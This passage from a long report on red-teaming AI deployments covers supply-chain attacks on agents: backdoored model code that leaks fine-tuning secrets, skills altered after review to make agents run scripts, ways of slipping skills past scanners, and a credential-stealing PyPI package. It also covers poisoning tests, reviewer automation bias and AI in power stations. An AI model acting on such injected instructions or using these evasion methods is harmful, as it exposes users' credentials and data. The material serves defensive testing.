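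A safe file format doesn't protect against code that comes with the weights. Some models include their own Python files, which an engineer has to agree to run before the model will load. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how a malicious author could use this code to steal secrets from private training data. The code runs during fine-tuning and prepares the model to reveal the secrets. Once the model is in service, the attacker gets them by sending it questions, as any customer could. At the retailer, the secrets might be addresses from old complaints. A team that watched the network for stolen data during training could miss this attack, since the data leaves later, in the model's replies.

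### Skills that change after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested whether people could rely on the usual signs that a skill is safe. The Hacker News (2026) describes how it did this:

1. AIR wrote a skill that supposedly built web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. Instead of setup instructions, the skill contained a link to a site that AIR owned.
2. The link led at first to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill.
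3. AIR got the skill into a public collection with about 36,000 stars, the marks of approval that users give on the code-sharing site GitHub, and advertised it on Instagram.
4. After people had installed it, AIR changed the page behind the link. The new page told agents to download and run a script.

The script sent AIR only the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, but nobody else has confirmed the figure, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is convincing whatever the true number, because the scanners examined only the bundle and the danger was on a page outside it.

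Scanners also miss things inside the bundle. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports getting malicious skills past Cisco's scanner and those of two public marketplaces, ClawHub's detector and three scanners used by skills.sh. One skill put 100,000 blank lines before the malicious code, and a scanner cut the file off before reaching it. Another sent the agent to an attacker's download site but described the site as the company's own, which fooled the models doing the scanning. Trail of Bits could rerun Cisco's scanner after each change, much like the adaptive attackers who beat the 12 published defences. Three of its four skills took less than an hour to make.

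A stricter scanner would also block legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for office documents contain a script that loads a compiled program in a way that looks highly suspicious, apparently to get around a restriction in the environment where the skills run.

Criminals already use delayed changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. The security vendor Zenity counted 1.7 million installations for one family of skills, though the number of victims may be lower because the same person may install a skill several times. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill gets the agent's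 full authority as soon as someone installs it, which makes such attacks attractive.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary by a factor of more than 100. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, about 20% of ClawHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed only 157 among 98,380 skills from two other collections, or 0.16%. The marketplaces themselves may be very different, but the method also affects the estimate. Liu and colleagues first searched for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched whether it tried to steal them or did anything else its description didn't mention. Fewer than one candidate in 25 was malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) observes that a scanner that raises many alarms may have found many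 malicious skills or may often be wrong.

The lower figure is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds. AIR's skill would have behaved normally in such a test until AIR changed the page.

### The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework

On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework to PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python packages. Agent-framework is Microsoft's free toolkit for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (McCarthy, Piper and Read, 2026), an analysis for the security vendor Wiz, puts the first upload at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later. Both versions were gone from PyPI by about 21:30.

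The attacker used an old feature of Python. Whenever Python starts, it reads certain small files in its package folder and runs any line in them that begins with "import". The malicious versions added one of these files, so the theft began the next time anyone started Python, even if they never used the toolkit. The program searched settings, files and up to 300 other running processes for passwords and access keys, and sent what it found to a free public web service. The toolkit kept working, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), so nobody had an obvious reason to investigate.

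The package gets almost 200,000 downloads a month, but the attack probably had far fewer victims. McCarthy, Piper and Read found that the attacker's free account had captured at most 50 requests. A single request could still contain the keys to a company's cloud systems.

An engineer who read Microsoft's source code would have found nothing wrong. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirmed for Microsoft that the malicious code was only in the published packages. Uninstalling the package with Python's normal tool starts Python, which runs the credential-stealing code again. Taylor advised affected users to replace every exposed password and key and rebuild from a clean copy. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft still had the source code offline at the start of December, with no date for its return. Wiz's researchers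 could not confirm how the attacker had gained the ability to publish.

Another real attack took place three weeks earlier. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in a marketplace run by the code editor Cursor. Anthropic's own copies had not been tampered with. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) found that the tampered copy gave attackers a lasting way to log in to the victim's computer.

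A cyber red team would understand both attacks without knowing anything about models. If it had only three weeks, it should probably start with packages, extensions and skills, because attackers have used them against real people, while the backdoors in weights described above were all experiments. A real backdoor would be hard to notice, though, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

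### What a client cannot authorise

The rules of engagement cover only what the retailer has the right to open to attack. The retailer can't give the team permission to plant poisoned pages for the model's developer to collect, take over a volunteer's PyPI account or bribe the labelling agency's staff. Even a harmless version of these attacks would affect strangers. AIR's test ran a script on the agents of people who presumably didn't know they were in an experiment, and collected their email addresses. A red team working for the retailer would struggle to show that anyone had authorised such a test.

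The retailer can ask its suppliers to take part. The labelling agency might agree, but a developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them attack its training process. The volunteer who maintains a free package has no contract with the retailer.

Red teams in cybersecurity already face this limit. A bank's red team can't break into the company that supplies the bank's accounting software, but it can assume that an attacker has done so and start from the access the attacker would have gained. To imitate the agent-framework attack, the retailer's team could add a package to the company's private store of approved software and have the package contact the team's server whenever Python starts. It could also leave fake passwords on the machines, as Liu and colleagues did. The team would then find out whether anyone notices the traffic, which real passwords the package could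 have reached, and how long the engineers take to find every copy.

The same approach partly works for a backdoored model. On a copy of the system, the team can replace the assistant's model with a simple program that requests the most damaging action at every step, such as refunding every order in full, and count how many requests the refund tool refuses. The team can run this test without knowing the backdoor's trigger. The test shows how much damage a backdoor could do, but not whether the real model has one.

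### Signatures and inventories

To sign a file, a supplier first computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The supplier then uses a secret key to produce a signature from the fingerprint. The retailer checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it.

If Cursor's marketplace had required Anthropic's signature, it would probably have blocked the tampered extension, provided the attackers didn't have the key. Requiring proof that a package came through the normal release process might also have stopped agent-framework 1.26.1, because that version had no matching release in Microsoft's source code.

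Signing does not catch a supplier's honest mistakes. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned pages would sign the weights in good faith, and the signature would be valid. AIR's skill would also have kept a valid signature, because AIR changed the web page and not the skill. An attacker who takes over the release process can even get genuine records of origin. Bansal's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* reports that a worm that infected 73 packages used such records to get past integrity checks. This short summary is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, since a record of origin shows where software came from and not whether it is safe.

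Trail of Bits and Taylor both recommend pinning, which means accepting only an exact version of a component. A retailer that had pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0 would have been safe on November 17. But a pin is only useful if the software enforces it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that AIR disclosed in September. Four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. A red team can test for this flaw by offering altered code under a pinned version and seeing whether the agent installs it.

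An inventory lists every component and its version. With one, the retailer would have known on November 18 which machines had the bad package, though an inventory doesn't prevent an attack. Taylor's list of places to look includes build logs, packaged copies of whole systems, and internal stores and caches. A hasty inventory could easily leave some of these out. The red team could name a package and time how long the engineers take to find every copy.

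For the complaint sorter, the inventory should also record the base model, the fine-tuning set and who labelled it. If the agency later discovers a dishonest employee, the retailer will know which model to retrain. An inventory is much less informative about the rented model, because the retailer can record its name and version but not the documents its developer trained it on. The inventory could also record the link in AIR's skill, but that would not show what the linked page contained on a particular day.

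### Tests with deliberate poison

The team can test the retailer's checks by poisoning something itself. For example, it could add a backdoor to five copies of the complaint sorter, mix them with fifteen clean copies and ask the engineers to find the bad ones. AISLE's experiment suggests that this would cost very little. If the engineers find all five, they can at least detect backdoors of that kind, but if they find none, their approval of the real model is almost no evidence that it is clean.

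With the agency's agreement, the team could also slip 250 poisoned examples into its next delivery of labelled complaints to see whether anyone at the retailer checks the delivery. Training a disposable copy of the model on them would show whether they create the backdoor. The team has to list everything it has poisoned and delete it all afterwards, because any examples left behind could put the backdoor in the retailer's real model.

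The weakness of these tests is that the testers choose the backdoor, and they will tend to choose one they have read about. An attacker who has read the same research can choose another. Still, Anthropic thinks that poisoning favours the defender somewhat, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender examines the data and the finished model. With prompt injection, the attacker can adapt after the defences are in place. The retailer can use the defender's advantage on its complaint sorter because it has both the weights and the fine-tuning data. For the rented model, it has to rely on the developer to examine them.

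## How can the people who operate an AI system be tested?

If a fraudster fools the retailer's assistant, the employee who approves refunds above £100 is the last person who can stop a large payment. Cyber red teams have tested employees for decades, mostly by trying to deceive them. Their methods would show whether the employee gives a password to a stranger on the phone, but not whether the employee notices when the assistant is wrong. Testing for that requires something closer to a psychology experiment.

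### What a phishing test measures

In a simulated phishing test, the red team or the company's own security department sends employees a fake email and counts how many click the link. In an impersonation test, someone phones or visits under a false identity, for example by posing as a client when calling an accounting firm's receptionist. Majumdar and colleagues treat both as social engineering, the part of cyber red-teaming that targets people.

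A phishing test can usefully measure more than clicks. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They also recorded dangerous actions, such as entering a password, and how often people reported a suspicious email. The reports were very useful, because a few alert employees could quickly warn the company about a new attack, and people kept reporting throughout the study. The training that employees received after falling for an email didn't make them more resistant, and it could even make them more likely to fall for the next one.

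The share of employees who click on a fake phishing email depends heavily on the email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten fake emails that a large Californian healthcare organisation sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. In the same study, employees in the training groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than a control group, whose members saw an error page when they clicked.

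Repeated attempts help the attacker here too. About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

### A reviewer who sees the case through the system

A phishing test checks whether an attacker can get in through an employee. A human in the loop has the different job of catching the machine's mistakes, and usually has to do it using information the machine has selected.

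Suppose a customer requests a £600 refund for a sofa and fools the assistant with text hidden in the complaint. The employee reads in the assistant's summary that the courier has confirmed the damage. Opening the delivery record would reveal the fraud, but nothing in the summary gives the employee a reason to check. An employee who would never fall for a phishing email might still approve this refund in twenty seconds.

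Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the tendency to use automated cues as a substitute for looking for information and thinking about it carefully. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, for instance by rejecting an honest customer whom the assistant described as suspicious.

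Lyell and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list included one medicine that would be clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For three others, it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

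| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The system included a reliable drug reference, and the researchers had told the students to check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong. Most of the students still followed the wrong alerts. The omission figure may exaggerate the effect of a missing alert alone, since a student who had just dealt with a false alert could easily have assumed that it was the only problem on the list.

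Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that read medical images, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

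### Experiments with language models

A language model gives reasons with its advice, which might make its mistakes either easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

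According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations. Those with the original version scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the altered version scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores presumably cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores more in the cases they affected than the overall difference suggests.

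*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a way to reduce the problem. The trial gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other developers' models judged the advice to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The retailer could copy the traffic light cheaply, but a message that misleads the assistant might also turn the light green.

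*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of overseeing an agent. The researchers asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

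Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often with steps that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.

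In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have given a correct answer, while a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

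These results suggest what the retailer's red team could record. A reviewer's confidence and amount of clicking and typing are nearly useless as measures. Time was more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. The red team would do better still to record whether the reviewer opened the document that contradicted the summary.

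### How much harm follows in practice

Experimenters plant many errors so that they have enough to analyse. A good system makes fewer, so the total harm from automation bias can be small even if people often follow wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with a model's help. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of these, by the study's strict definition, pathologists adopted the error and did worse because of it. Their diagnoses got better with the model's help more often than they got worse.

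This is a good argument for giving pathologists the model. It is less reassuring about fraud, because nobody was trying to make the pathology model fail. The retailer's assistant may also be right about 98% of ordinary complaints, but a fraudster will look for the kinds it gets wrong and send those. The red team therefore needs to know how often reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes, not just how often it makes them.

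### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is malicious. A reviewer catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, and each flag goes to the retailer's fraud investigator. These sound like good figures, but out of 100,000 requests:

- 100 are malicious, and the reviewer flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the reviewer flags 1,998 of them.

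The investigator receives 2,088 alarms, of which 90 (about 4%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests.

A test with equal numbers of malicious and honest requests would hide this. If the red team gave the same reviewer 500 of each, the reviewer would flag 450 malicious requests and 10 honest ones, so 98% of the alarms would be real. The reviewer's error rates are the same in both calculations, and only the proportion of malicious requests has changed.

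In practice the error rates would probably change as well, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. An attacker who understands these lapses can exploit them, so a test of the reviewer should cover inattention as well as deception.

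A related problem for the investigator is alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research in hospitals, describes it as both a change in behaviour, in which people override more alerts, and a change in thinking, from deliberate judgement to habit. Security teams suffer from it too. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the American retailer Target, where a vendor's alerts had been missed among unimportant ones.

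Alert fatigue has at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. People may be overloaded with alerts that tell them little, or they may get used to any alert they see repeatedly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared the two using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per appointment. Acceptance also fell when more reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't steadily decline.

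This fits overload better than habituation, though records alone can't prove the cause. For the retailer, it suggests removing repeated warnings about the same customer before hiring another investigator. The red team should also be careful not to treat every dismissed alert as a failure, because when 96% of alarms are false, an investigator who is doing the job properly will dismiss most of them.

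### When two safeguards make the same mistake

Now suppose the retailer adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the reviewer. The filter misses 10% of malicious requests, and the reviewer, tested separately, misses 30%. The share that gets past both is 3% only if the reviewer also misses 30% of the malicious requests that the filter lets through.

Out of 1,000 malicious requests, the filter lets 100 through. If the reviewer is as good at spotting these as any others, 30 succeed, for a combined miss rate of 3%. This assumes that the filter and the reviewer make errors independently, which is doubtful. The reviewer may check less carefully, believing that the filter has already removed the fraud. The 100 requests that got past the filter may also be the best forgeries, which would fool a careful person too. At worst, the reviewer approves all 100, and the combined miss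 rate is 10%, the same as with the filter alone.

The experiment with medical students gives an idea of how large the first effect could be. The students missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines when they had no alerts and 77.8% when the alerts were wrong. If reviewers behaved the same way behind a filter that misses 10% of malicious requests, about 7.8% of them would get past both, compared with 4.9% if the errors were independent.

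The retailer still has reason to keep automated warnings. The students missed only 8.3% of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were correct. With alerts that were right nine times out of ten, they would have missed about 15% overall, which is far better than 49.1%. The red team should collect malicious requests that have already got past the filter and measure how many the reviewer stops, rather than report the filter's and the reviewer's miss rates separately and let the managers multiply them.

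### Planting cases in ordinary work

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that airports already use on baggage screeners. Many countries require this system, called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the picture learns immediately that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

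The retailer's red team could plant fraudulent requests among the real ones in the same way. It should do this during normal shifts, with the usual caseload and interruptions, because their effects are hard to predict. Interruptions made no clear difference to the medical students' automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds that the research on time pressure is inconsistent.

Planting cases at the realistic rate gives the team too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If the reviewers handle 400 large refunds a day, planting one case in 1,000 gives the team about two a week, or six by the end of its three-week engagement. At one in 100, the team would have about 60, but the reviewers would start to expect fraud.

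In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained one. When the researchers added extra trials that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that this happened because the target seemed more common. A test with many planted cases will therefore make the reviewers look better than they normally are. The team could run the denser test first and treat its result as optimistic, then have the retailer continue planting cases at a lower rate for a year.

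In the letter experiments, the improvement was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones, which weakens the case for planting cases permanently. Reviewers who see many doctored photographs may get better at spotting those but not false delivery notes. Adding a second reviewer could work as well as planting cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, although Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a second reader overcomes the problem of rare targets.

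The team also needs several kinds of planted case because the result of a test built on a single trick would mostly reflect how hard that trick is to spot. In the coding experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects depending on the task, an even wider range than for the phishing emails. Some of the planted cases should be honest requests that the assistant wrongly recommends rejecting. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

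### Comparing the reviewer with and without the assistant

If a reviewer misses a third of the planted frauds, the retailer can't tell whether the assistant caused the misses or the reviewer would have missed them anyway. The team should therefore randomly assign each case to be reviewed either with the assistant's summary or with only the original complaint and records.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a similar design in a study of websites that manipulate their visitors. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser. The researchers chose Operator because it was the most robust agent they had tested, and they didn't want the comparison to just show people correcting a weak one. They didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

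The team could also ask reviewers to make a decision from the original documents, then show them the summary and let them change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an earlier proposal to measure automation bias by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. This is a cleaner measure, but it will probably underestimate the bias in ordinary work, because a reviewer who has already read the documents is better prepared than one who starts with the summary.

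Measuring the system alone is also worthwhile. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors who used AI for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI by itself in any of the trials. If the same is true of refunds, the retailer may still want a person to be accountable for large payments, but it shouldn't count that person as an extra layer of detection.

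With thirty planted cases in each group, only large differences will be convincing. A reviewer who misses nine out of thirty could have a true miss rate between about 15% and nearly 50%.

Approval is also only one of the ways people control an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it while it ran. A test of the refund reviewer does not test the manager who chose the £100 limit. If reviewers miss most of the planted cases, lowering that limit won't help, because it would send them more cases to review.

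### Consent and debriefing

Unlike a server, an employee who fails a test may be embarrassed or afraid of losing their job. The tests that work best can also be the most upsetting. Three of the ten fake emails in the healthcare study got more than 15% of recipients to click, and they were about holiday, the dress code and a traffic ticket. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of phishing training at a company, found that the training could cause misunderstandings and make employees overconfident. It also found that people fell for phishing less because of ignorance than because of inattention, which is hard to fix by teaching them more.

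Full disclosure would spoil the test, because reviewers who know which case is fake will look harder at it. In the coding experiment, participants saw after the first three tasks which of their solutions had failed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. One participant said the results had suggested there "might be a trap in the questions," though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

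The usual compromise is to tell people that tests will happen without telling them when. Employees at the healthcare organisation knew about the phishing simulations and were assured that the results would not affect their employment. Outside researchers saw only anonymous data. Some employees who clicked were shown training material, but there was no other debriefing. Lyell and colleagues went further by getting informed consent from their medical students, telling them beforehand that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and debriefing them at the end.

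The retailer should follow the second example as far as it can. It could tell the reviewers that some requests over the next three months will be fake, explain what it will record, and let them object. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so a promise not to use the results against them matters more than their signed consent. Afterwards, the team should show each reviewer the planted cases and ask what was on the screen at the time. A reviewer might point out that opening the delivery record takes four clicks and that the retailer expects a decision every minute. Those are faults in the design of the job, which the retailer would miss if the report only listed who had failed.

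Airport screening is stricter, since poor results lead to compulsory training. This may be reasonable when a missed bomb could kill people, but it changes the purpose of the exercise. If individual scores have consequences, reviewers have a reason to look for signs that a case is fake and to warn each other. A red team that wants to know whether the whole arrangement works should report results for the group without naming individuals.

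To keep the planted cases from causing harm, the team should use invented customers and block any payment after the reviewer approves it. It should also make sure the extra work doesn't delay refunds to real customers.

### The strain on the testers

Testing an AI system can also harm the testers. People who test whether a chatbot will describe child abuse or encourage suicide have to read what it writes, and cyber red teams don't usually have to read such material. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to that faced by content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Majumdar and colleagues add that adversarial thinking can be harmful, as well as the content. Unlike a moderator, who judges what other people have written, a red-teamer has to imagine being an abuser or a person in despair and write convincingly in that role until the model produces the harmful material.

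Sinha and colleagues want teams to limit testers' exposure to harmful content and to provide recovery services. Exposure is hard to avoid completely. One program can write most of the attacks and another can sort the replies, but automated judges make mistakes, so someone still has to read the worst replies.

The retailer's red team may need only a few such conversations to see how the assistant responds to a customer in distress. The rules of engagement should specify who will conduct them, for how many hours, and whom the testers can talk to afterwards. They should also let a tester stop without giving a reason. The budget has to cover this support from the start, because a team that discovers the need in the third week will probably have no money left for it.

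## What does critical-infrastructure testing add?

Testing critical infrastructure can injure people because it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes. A mistake by the retailer's red team may take the website down for an afternoon, but a mistake at a power station can black out a town, and a wrong setting at a waterworks can put too much chlorine in the drinking water.

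Suppose a company owns a power station with one large generator and hires a red team. The team can't begin by scanning every machine, as a scanner did at the accountancy firm, because some older controllers freeze when they receive unexpected traffic. The team first attacks the office network, where a crash would only be a nuisance. If it finds a way from there towards the controllers, it asks for permission before continuing. With permission, it may look around the control network, but it sends commands only to a replica, such as a spare controller connected to a simulated generator. A railway might do the same with signalling equipment on a closed stretch of track.

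An engineer from the power station follows the work and can stop it at any time. The engineer knows things the testers don't, for instance that the backup cooling pump is away for repair this week. The rules of engagement also list conditions that end the day's testing, such as a real alarm or a cold evening when the town needs all the power the station can supply.

Testing a replica of a power station's controller is safer than testing the real one, but the results are weaker. The replica may run newer software, and it won't have a modem that a contractor installed at the station and forgot about. An attack that fails on the replica may therefore still work at the station.

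### Where AI sits in a power station

Engineers often describe such a site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the offices at the top. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries used the model to organise their advice on AI in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table gives examples from that document.

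| Level | What it contains | What AI might do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Learn from the sensors' readings |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Spot odd readings or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the control system for one process | Warn operators about early signs of equipment trouble |
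| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predict when machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers and company-wide systems | Improve workflows or look for intruders |

Most AI models at levels 0 to 3 predict or classify. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels.

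An attacker often starts at the top level, with an office worker's email, and works down. Companies put barriers between the levels to prevent this, but AI needs data from the bottom level, and the model may run at the top or in a vendor's cloud. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the model, which has no standing connection back in. This is sensible, but it blocks only the electronic route. If the model's output indicates that the generator is healthy, a person still carries that advice back down to the machine.

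### What the nine agencies advise

The advice is voluntary. Its firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT), because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it.

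They warn about model drift, a loss of accuracy when new data stops resembling the training data. If the power station changes its fuel, readings that used to mean trouble may become normal. A red team's result from March may then be out of date by September, even though nobody has changed the model. Drift could also hide an attack, because staff may blame the new fuel for the worsening predictions.

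False alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators from real problems. CISA and its partners want companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A red team could send plausible false alarms to a training simulator and see whether the operators still notice a real one.

Operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, as the experiments on automation bias would predict, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies suggest teaching them to check the model against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or what they can see and hear themselves. Human oversight is one of the main remedies for an unreliable model, but it gets weaker as people come to depend on the model. A written procedure can't show whether this has happened. A more informative test would be to switch off the AI on the simulator and have operators work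 without it for an hour.

Some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to find out where the model runs, what it was built from and whether the vendor trains on their data. Buyers should also be able to switch the AI features off. The vendor should warn them if it discovers that the AI can give bad advice, even if the software has no ordinary flaw. A red team can check the off switch on a test bench by disconnecting the device from the internet and seeing whether it still controls the pump.

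The agencies recommend testing the AI first on dedicated equipment, where crude simulations allow quick repeats, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only after that in the working plant. The guidance mentions AI red-teaming only in a short entry in a list of ways to monitor a maintenance model, and it doesn't explain how to do it.

Finally, every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. The company should decide in advance how poor the model's output must become before switching. A written plan for this can easily be wrong, and a red team can test it by making the model on the replica fail.

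### From a false reading to a worn bearing

The guidance includes a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It names one risk of a wrong prediction, which is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably be more interested in persuading them to replace it too late. At the power station, this might happen as follows:

1. A bearing that supports the generator's spinning shaft begins to wear. A sensor at level 0 records that its vibration has risen from 2 to 4 millimetres per second.
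2. The historian at level 3 stores the readings and sends a copy to a database on the business network, where the maintenance model runs.
3. An attacker who has broken into that database replaces the new readings with last year's, from when the bearing was healthy.
4. The model does exactly what its designers intended and predicts no failure in the next 30 days.
5. The maintenance manager has a planned shutdown next week, sees the prediction and postpones the new bearing until spring.
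6. The bearing gets worse. When the vibration reaches 7 millimetres per second, a switch shuts the generator down.

The switch has its own sensor and a direct wire to the generator's shutdown circuit. It doesn't use the model, the database or the network, so the attacker can't reach it from a computer. It stops the shaft before anything breaks loose and injures someone. The town still loses power, and the repair costs more than a new bearing would have.

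All this depends on the switch being independent of the model. If the engineers had saved money by having the switch read the model's sensor through the same controller, an attacker who got into the controller could have falsified the readings for both. The red team should therefore list everything each safeguard shares with the model.

A technician with a handheld vibration meter could have caught the fraud weeks earlier. An operator could have done the same by comparing the model's prediction with the control-room screen, which still showed the true reading because the attacker had altered only the copy.

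The team can test almost every step safely. It can feed last year's readings to a copy of the model and ask the maintenance manager what to do about the prediction. During the next planned shutdown, the station's engineers can send the switch a test signal while the generator is stopped.

### A red team that reached the readings

CISA's red teams attack infrastructure organisations at their request. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes how one team spent about three months attacking an unnamed American organisation. The test was not about AI, but it showed that an attacker can get at equipment readings without reaching the control network.

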